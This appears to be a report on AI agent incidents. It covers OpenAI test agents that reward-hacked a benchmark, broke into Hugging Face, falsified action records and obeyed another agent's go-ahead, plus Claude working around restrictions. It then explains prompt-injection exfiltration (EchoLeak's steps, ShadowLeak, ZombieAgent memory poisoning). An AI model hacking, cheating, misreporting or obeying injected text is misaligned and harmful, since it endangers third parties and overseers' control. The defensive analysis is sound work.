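The break-in began on a Saturday. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's live service to having administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of connected servers. Unlike AISI's simulated companies, Hugging Face had people defending it, but they did not stop the intrusion until Monday.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the breach to software that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

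*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days. That averages about 160 an hour. The records came from logs on one outside machine that the agents had used, so the full number was probably higher. Hugging Face analysed them with an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first had refused.

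OpenAI was slower. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By then the agents had started attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which set off the alarm on 19 July, eleven days after agents had reached the internet. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, so both companies had probably been investigating the same incident.

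OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. In late May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who led the July response did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but did not run it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This comparison is favourable because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

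### What the agents reached

Agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one of the servers they ran on. The agents collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the staff messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed merging the change into the company's code, but nobody accepted it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets and applications.

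The agents took little compared with what they could have reached. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. They also read some technical records of search queries. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied part of a private test dataset into a public one.

The agents also affected customers of other companies. They broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not compromise Modal's own platform. The agents also stored stolen credentials and other files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". By July, OpenAI had counted four services on which agents had reached accounts. In two of those cases, the agents only looked at the accounts, according to Fortune (2026).

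The attack on OpenAI itself ended with agents gaining administrator access to a research cluster, but it did not affect customers' data. Agents running a third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, took part in this attack using material that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down the agents that broke in first would not have been enough.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and informed the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, rebuilt its cluster, and stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold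 in late August.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face believes the agents inferred that its website might host ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI gives broadly the same explanation. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend.

The difficulty of the test helps explain why the agents tried so hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these are impossible because the flaw in the program can't be exploited. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47). The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join in the longer they were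 allowed to work.

METR's investigation showed that this explanation was incomplete. Within about four hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some agents were also looking for solutions.

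OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

The evidence about motive comes mostly from the models' written reasoning. Such text does not always reliably show why a model acts, but it is more credible here because the agents openly planned in it to cheat and to tamper with records of their actions, and did not seem interested in falsifying the reasoning itself. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of actions. These falsifications were all small tests, meant to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

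METR's account has limits. The investigators had six days on site and more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the research model. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

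### Neither an order nor a wish to do harm

When a person orders an attack, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, that person wants something from the victim. Investigators can look for them, a company can ban their accounts, and a government can threaten to punish them. None of these measures would have worked here, because no human ordered the breach. Nobody called it off either. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

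One agent considered running commands on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as approval, although the sender had no authority to approve anything.

There is no sign that the agents set out to hurt Hugging Face. They did not demand money, and the customer data they took was related to the test. But many of them recognised that their actions were unethical and outside their task. METR found that the agents joined in because they expected the results to help them cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

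The 533 agents were not a typical sample, because most had found each other while looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure may not apply to all the agents. Some agents refused, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The attacker's motive makes little difference to the victim's immediate response. Hugging Face had to treat every credential the agents reached as stolen, and its first announcement described what looked like an ordinary attacker using an agentic framework. Motive matters more for predicting who might be attacked next. A company may conclude that nobody would want to attack it, but an agent may attack simply because it guesses that the company has something useful for its task.

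### Other unintended actions

Agents other than OpenAI's have also affected the outside world during tests. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had acted against real people during a test. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude acting on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case from July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

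Anthropic considers the impact of these actions minimal, and nothing it described is comparable to the Hugging Face breach. The pattern is similar, though, because in most cases a model met an obstacle and carried on. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies. These vary widely in seriousness, so the count is a better guide to how common the behaviour is than to how much damage to expect.

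### A security failure, an alignment failure or both

Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first described the breach as "a significant security incident". By late August, the company was also calling the agents' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what their developers intended. What OpenAI should fix depends partly on which description is right.

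The breach was arguably a security failure, because agents in a properly isolated environment can't attack anybody, however badly they behave. OpenAI gave its agents access to a shared service with unknown flaws, did not monitor their reasoning, and let a suspicious run continue in June. Better precautions at any of these points might have prevented the breach.

However, good isolation only contains the behaviour, and OpenAI found signs that its own training had encouraged it. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and some of them earned rewards. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. A model with these habits will look for the next gap in its isolation, and companies increasingly choose to give models access to the internet and to real accounts. Anthropic responded to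 its own incidents by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, but customers who use an agent to send email or buy things can't do the same.

OpenAI also reports that its agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But if that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and only one agent was needed to find the 14 credentials that it shared with the rest.

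The chances of the two failures multiply. If a company runs 20,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of trying to break out, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the company should expect two escapes (20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). One may be enough if that agent can tell the others how it escaped. Halving either chance would halve the expected number of escapes, so security and alignment work both help, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

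OpenAI's plans cover both. It is isolating its tests more strictly and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluations where its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call investigated and decided that stopping was unnecessary. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

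Outsiders have checked the alignment side of OpenAI's account more thoroughly than the security side. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the compromise. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it was advising OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation is independent evidence of what happened on its systems, but not of what OpenAI could have prevented.

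One of METR's investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack was a major warning because it showed that agents can cooperate on a serious intrusion without instructions. The suggestion that it might be the last is harder to support, since similar incidents have since given further warning.

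### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety precautions and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices in question, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

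The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation for the breach. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. On this view, whether the breach was a failure of security or of alignment matters less, since OpenAI was responsible for both.

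OpenAI's own report supports part of this argument. In it, OpenAI describes the warnings in May and June and accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It also attributes the breach to a rare and unexpected combination of events, including previously unknown flaws. Both can be true, because a company can have good reason to expect that an agent will find a flaw without being able to predict which one.

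Another claim in the complaint fits the published timeline less well. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alarm on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before that alarm.

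The most serious new allegation is that OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint mentions attacks on a foreign government's health databases, among other targets, and accuses OpenAI of withholding details of most incidents. If the figure is right, the Hugging Face breach is hard to regard as an isolated accident. But the complaint does not establish how many of these cases involved an outside victim, and no court has tested its claims yet.

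OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. METR's findings and the incidents at Anthropic support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not show whether OpenAI took adequate precautions, which is what the state disputes.

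Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, under that law. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, even if he did not intend the damage, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents. A prosecutor would therefore have trouble finding a person who intended the unauthorised access. California's civil case depends instead on what OpenAI knew, what it told the public and what precautions it took.

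## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft's assistant leak data

AI systems can also be the targets of attacks. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to an attacker. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and made it public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

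There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. But its cause lies in how language models read text, so it is not specific to Microsoft.

### How the data could get out

Employees ask Copilot about their company's work, which the model did not learn about in training. So before the model answers, ordinary software searches for relevant material and adds it to the text the model reads, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, the company's internal sites and Teams chats, according to the researchers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

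Only employees can put questions to Copilot, but anybody can send an employee an email. The attack used this in five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions. It has no malicious attachment, and it stays in the mailbox.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The search picks out the email as relevant, along with private files or messages.
3. The model receives the question, the private material and the email together, and treats the text in the email as an instruction.
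4. It puts private details into the web address of an image that forms part of its answer.
5. The employee's program tries to load the image. Its request contains the address, so the private details reach the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and the researchers found a way past each one.

EchoLeak needed no click because programs normally load images automatically. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak in which the private data was hidden in a link that the employee had to click. Training staff not to click on strange links would not have helped against EchoLeak.

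A "zero-click" attack can still depend on something the victim does. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the leak happened only when the employee used Copilot and the search retrieved the email. The study relies on published material and did not reproduce the attack, but Ravia's report also describes retrieval in response to a question. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) says that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which suggests that the email could trigger the leak on its own.

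The attack worked only if a user's question brought up the email, but this would not have protected a regular user for long. If each question had a 2% chance of bringing up the email, the chance of it coming up at least once in 50 questions would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The attacker would only have had to wait, and could also have written to many employees at once.

The leak could include anything in the model's context: the conversation so far, the material it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. This is less than everything the employee could open, so an attacker who wanted a particular document would have needed the employee to ask about something related to it.

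### Severity, fix and effect on customers

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. The US standards agency NIST gave it 7.5, or "high". According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both gave the flaw the highest possible score for ease of exploitation, because an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. But Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component to other systems and that an attacker might be able to alter some data, while NIST assumed neither.

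Under the standard CVSS formula, counting damage to other systems would raise NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and counting the possibility of altered data would add the remaining 0.7. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and the mailboxes and files it reads count as separate systems. Both scores measure potential rather than actual harm.

The fix took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems in May. He called five months very long for a flaw like this, and thought it was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knows of no setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

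Microsoft said no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory also ruled out use of the flaw in real attacks. Aim knew of no victims, and three days after the disclosure CISA listed exploitation as "none".

These statements are probably not independent, because only Microsoft has full records of what Copilot did. A victim might have seen only a broken image and would have had little reason to complain. The claim that nobody was harmed therefore depends mainly on Microsoft's own checks. Nothing published contradicts it, and Aim, which had an interest in showing that the flaw was serious, accepted it.

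### Instructions and data in one stream of text

EchoLeak is a case of indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that an application combines outside text with the user's request and gives both to the model. The model then uses all the text it has to predict what comes next, one token at a time.

Developers can label outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft does this, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the label is also just text, and no mechanism forces the model to follow it. Gruss compares such a system to a person who follows every instruction he reads.

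A plain text file can carry an injection without containing any malicious software, and so can an image or a recording if the model accepts those. A virus scanner would find nothing wrong with the file, because it is harmless until a language model reads it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that connecting a model to outside sources blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can control the model through material that somebody else asks it to read. Before the paper, most people had assumed that a chatbot's attacker would be the person typing to it.

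The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on assistants they had built, using prepared content to avoid harming anyone. In one test, text on a web page made Bing Chat try to persuade the user to reveal their name, which the attacker could collect. In another, an email made a test assistant forward the same email to people in the user's address book, so the attack could have spread from one assistant to the next. The researchers did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, but many worked on the first try.

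The paper also predicted attacks on assistants that read email and have access to personal data. It mentions Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the researchers could not test because they had no access. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, so Microsoft knew about the general problem almost two years before Aim found EchoLeak.

Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection could steal real data from a product in use. Willison (2025), a software developer who has followed these attacks closely, called it an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim: in earlier attacks, the user had to point the chatbot to the malicious material, or the attacker could take only certain kinds of data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction. That seems a fair description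 of what was new, although the basic method was already known.

### Why prompt injection may be worse than database injection

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases.

Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the customer's name. A careless programmer might have the site insert the visitor's text directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then change what the database does, perhaps making it list every customer's orders.

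A parameterised query reliably prevents this attack. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database fixes what the command does before it uses the text, so it treats anything the visitor types as a customer name to search for, even if the text looks like a command. The programmer does not have to guess what an attacker might type.

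A language model has no such blank. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, argues that this difference makes comparing the two attacks dangerous. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, writes that security specialists who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. He thinks there may never be one, because the model makes no distinction between data and instructions that a developer could enforce.

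Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack, like SQL injection, mixes trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the cause but worries that the name will lead people to expect a complete fix. A company that expects one may connect a model to its most sensitive systems while it waits.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, including files the sender of the email had no access to. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix this flaw in a language model, so they should limit what the model can do when someone deceives it.

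Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A filter that scans incoming text for injections is probabilistic. An attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past it, as with a model's refusals, and an email that gets through once may also work against every other company with the same filter.

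Filters still help because they stop careless attackers and give defenders a chance to notice repeated attempts. David C advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. That advice also applies to the real-time protection against attacks like EchoLeak that Aim sells and promotes in its own report.

Whether prompt injection is worse than SQL injection depends on what one compares. SQL injection led to about a decade of break-ins and data leaks, peaking around 2010, before safer methods became the norm. EchoLeak has no known victims. The NCSC is worried about the future, because companies are adding language models to most of their software, as they once added databases to their websites, but this time without a known fix. David C says only that prompt injection "may" never have one. Gruss points to research on models that separate instructions from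 data more clearly, but a company choosing an assistant today can't rely on that research succeeding.

### Three conditions for a leak

Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

- The system has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
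- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

Copilot met all three conditions. It read the employee's files and messages, it read email from strangers, and its answers could make a program contact an outside server. None of these is a flaw by itself, and the first two are much of why people want such an assistant.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides EchoLeak into four parts. Three match Willison's conditions, and the fourth is that the model follows instructions in the text it retrieves. Willison assumes this will happen, since nobody can reliably prevent it. His conditions therefore show which systems are exposed, but not how likely a leak is. That also depends on how well the model resists such instructions and what filters surround it.

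If the conditions are right, removing any one of them from the EchoLeak case should prevent the leak.

**Without private data**, the email could still have given the model instructions, but there would have been nothing worth stealing. Removing access to that data is the least practical change, because an assistant that can't see a company's files can't answer questions about them. Restricting access to some files is more realistic, and Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files and keep Copilot from using them. This limits what a successful attack can take, but confidential information that employees type into the conversation could still leak.

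**Without untrusted content**, the instructions would never have reached the model. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot were designed never to use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot would then miss relevant messages from new customers or suppliers. An attacker might also get around the rule by taking over a colleague's account, or by sending a document that an employee saves among the company's own files.

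Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot could answer each question from either internal or outside material, and combine them only if the user asks. An employee could still have a stranger's email summarised, but the model would not have access to private files at the same time. Ravia reports that the attack also worked over several turns of a conversation, so the separation would have to last for the whole conversation. Otherwise, instructions from an email used in one answer could still be in the model's context when the employee later asks about a private file.

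If the assistant had been unable to send data out, the model might still have followed the email's instructions and picked out the private details. But they would have stayed on the employee's screen, perhaps in a strange answer, and the attacker would have received nothing. Willison notes that companies usually fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, perhaps because users lose little when an assistant cannot show images from unknown websites. Ordinary software can also enforce this block, whatever the model does.

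EchoLeak passes the test, since removing any one condition would have stopped it. A table in Reddy and Gujral's study seems to contradict this. In it, they rate the separation of outside and internal material as failing to stop data from leaving without a click, although they write elsewhere that this separation would make EchoLeak fail. The table most likely rates each defence against each step separately, and keeping out an email does not close the channel through which data leaves. The ratings are theoretical, because the researchers ran no experiments.

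It is hard to find and close every route by which data can leave. Before publishing its 2025 account, Microsoft had blocked an earlier leak through images and some kinds of untrusted link. The account lists other possible routes, including any tool that can write to a public place. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the team that found EchoLeak disclosed three more email leaks in Copilot in December 2026, which used different routes and had already been patched by Microsoft.

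Data can leak through channels that do not look like communication. Microsoft gives the example of a tool whose use an outsider can observe. If the private data determines whether the model uses the tool, the attacker learns one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so 20 such answers are enough to identify it (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Copying a long document this way would be very slow, but passwords and codes are short enough to leak in relatively few answers.

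When a product needs to be able to send data out, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. This works like the approval gates in an intrusion, except that the potential victim makes the decision. Requiring consent would not have stopped EchoLeak unless Microsoft had also asked before loading images, and few people think of displaying a picture as sending a message. It also becomes less practical as assistants do more by themselves, because an agent saves users little work if they have to approve every web page it opens.

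## Leaks through research agents, coding assistants and personal agents

In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's own program loaded an image for Copilot's answer. AI assistants have since gained the ability to open web pages, read several of a user's accounts, remember things between conversations and run code. Security researchers have shown how attackers could use each of these abilities to steal data.

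Radware's *ShadowLeak* and *ZombieAgent* describe attacks on ChatGPT that the security company's own researchers tested. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's AI agents, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more in Microsoft's Copilot. All four reports concern demonstrations.

| Case | Product | Finder | Data at risk | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
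| ShadowLeak, 2025 | ChatGPT's Deep Research | Radware | Email | Web request from OpenAI's servers | OpenAI, August 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Noma Security | Customer and sales records | Request to an outside server | Salesforce, 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, 2026 | ChatGPT with connected apps and memory | Radware | Email, files, code, past chats and memories | Web requests from OpenAI's servers, repeated in later chats | OpenAI, December 2025 |
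| ReLeak, 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Confidential company data | Images, generated files and code that Copilot ran | Microsoft, September to November 2026 |

### Leaks from the provider's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In Radware's demonstration, an attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user later asks Deep Research to study that day's emails. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one about an employee, follows the hidden instructions, and sends the employee's name and address to the attacker's server. The user sees nothing unusual on the screen.

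The researchers' first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. Their final version worked every time in repeated tests. Radware does not say how many tests it ran, and even ten successes in ten tests would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. The user in the demonstration also asked the agent to check every source that might help, which made it more likely to follow a link in an email.

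In EchoLeak, the request that carried the data came from an employee's computer, so the company could in principle have detected it. In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the web address from OpenAI's servers, so the company's firewall and its monitoring of staff computers could not detect the request. The company's email service might record that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, but the employee had asked it to do that.

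The agent could also reach more websites. AI companies often allow images in answers only from a list of known websites, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open. Such a limit would be hard to impose on a research agent because its job includes finding pages that nobody listed in advance.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

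The ReLeak attacks on Copilot began as EchoLeak did, with an email that the victim did not have to open and a later question about work. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways for the data to leave:

- Microsoft's search service, Bing, fetched an image whose web address contained the data.
- Copilot put the data in a link inside a document it created, and Microsoft's systems contacted that address later, while processing the file.
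- Code that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft had meant to cut that code off from the network.

In all three, the request that reached the attacker seems to have come from Microsoft's systems. The document route could also work after the conversation ended, so someone watching only the conversation would miss it.

Showing images, writing documents and running code are useful features, but each created a new way for data to leak. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft did fix these flaws faster than EchoLeak, which took five months. It closed the leak through code four to seven weeks after Cato's report and the other two after about 12 to 16 weeks.

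### More accounts and more ways in

ChatGPT's connections to other services became generally available in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. A user can link Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Teams, GitHub and other services with a few clicks. Radware points out that in an attack, each connected service can both deliver the hidden instructions and hold the data the attacker wants.

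The number of combinations therefore grows with the square of the number of services. A user who connects only email has one combination, while a user who connects eight services has 64. In 56 of those, the instructions arrive through one service and the data comes from another. For example, instructions in a shared document could expose email, or instructions in a support ticket could expose program code. A company that checks the security of each service separately could miss all 56.

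Anyone can use some of these entry points. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that use those records. The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves what prospective customers type into a website form. An attacker could put instructions in the form and wait for an agent to read them.

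The data at risk included email addresses, information about possible sales and historical records, according to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*. Noma Security reported the flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, on 28 July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired address that attackers could have exploited. Such a list helps only while trustworthy people control every address on it.

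A leak from an assistant can also lead to a larger intrusion. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw in Copilot that could expose emails, meeting details, files and login codes after a single click. An attacker who already had an employee's password could use one of these codes to complete a two-step login to the employee's account, if they entered it before it expired.

In most of these attacks, the attacker has to write the instructions without knowing what the mailbox contains. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrated an attack that let the attacker explore a company's data interactively. After the victim asked Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker could send questions to the victim's Copilot, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, calls this the first publicly documented attack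 of its kind.

### Instructions that stay in memory

ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about the user for use in later answers. In ZombieAgent, Radware used a file to plant instructions in that memory. After the user shared the file with ChatGPT, the assistant carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats.

A one-time leak exposes whatever the assistant has read for one request, while a planted instruction can expose every later conversation. Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December. A user whose assistant picked up such an instruction on the day of the report, and who held five conversations a day, could have had about 400 conversations exposed before the fix.

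OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected accounts but had only partly succeeded. It had also tightened the rules on opening web addresses after attacks like ShadowLeak, but Radware got around those too. Both protections blocked particular attack routes but did not make the model harder to deceive.

Memory also weakens a defence that researchers proposed after EchoLeak, keeping outside and internal material in separate conversations. An instruction stored in memory carries over from one conversation to the next, so memory would have to be separated too. That would make memory less useful, since people want an assistant to remember what it learned from their documents.

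An attacker can do harm by altering an assistant's memory, without stealing anything. Radware's researchers changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and harmful medical advice.

The most serious version of ZombieAgent, which planted lasting instructions, was not zero-click, although Radware (2026) describes the flaw that way in its press release and suggests that a single email could start a growing campaign. In the full report, the email was enough for a one-time theft once the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. To plant the lasting instructions, the attacker needed the user to share a file. This is a small obstacle, since people give chatbots files all the time.

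The problem has affected Microsoft as well as OpenAI. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that used Copilot's memory and could leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

A fix that stops data from leaking may not remove instructions already planted in memory. Radware does not say whether OpenAI searched existing memories for them. Any that remain could still distort the answers a user receives.

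### From one assistant to the next

ZombieAgent could also spread. The assistant collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, where ordinary software emailed the same malicious message to each address. In the 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, by contrast, the assistant forwarded the email itself.

Whether such an attack grows or dies out depends on how many new victims each victim leads to. Suppose the server emails ten people from each inbox. If 5% of them have a vulnerable assistant that reads the message, each victim leads to 0.5 new ones on average, and the attack reaches about two people in total before it stops (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If 20% have one, each victim leads to two more on average, and the tenth round alone would bring about 1,000 new victims (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

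The turning point in this example is 10%. An attack that dies out while few people connect an assistant to their email could spread widely once many do, even if the assistants are no easier to deceive. A real attack would spread more slowly, because many people in an office write to the same colleagues and spam filters look for identical messages. Radware demonstrated the steps but did not release anything that spread.

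This can also happen without email when agents message each other directly. During the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI agent dropped its objections after another told it to go ahead, and no outside attacker was involved.

### Coding assistants

Coding assistants often meet all three conditions for a leak. They work with private code and the passwords stored near it, they read text written by outsiders, and many can run commands or contact other machines. Radware lists project descriptions and problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub as possible carriers of hidden instructions. It demonstrated ShadowLeak using Gmail and did not measure how well the attack would work through GitHub.

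A coding assistant can also leak secrets when nobody is attacking it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, shared program settings that often include passwords. This exposed live passwords. The assistant also read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

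The assistant had a legitimate task, met an obstacle and looked further than it needed to, like the OpenAI agent that searched for a missing file in May 2026. There were no malicious instructions for a filter to catch, but keeping live passwords off the machine or out of the assistant's reach would have helped.

### Personal agents

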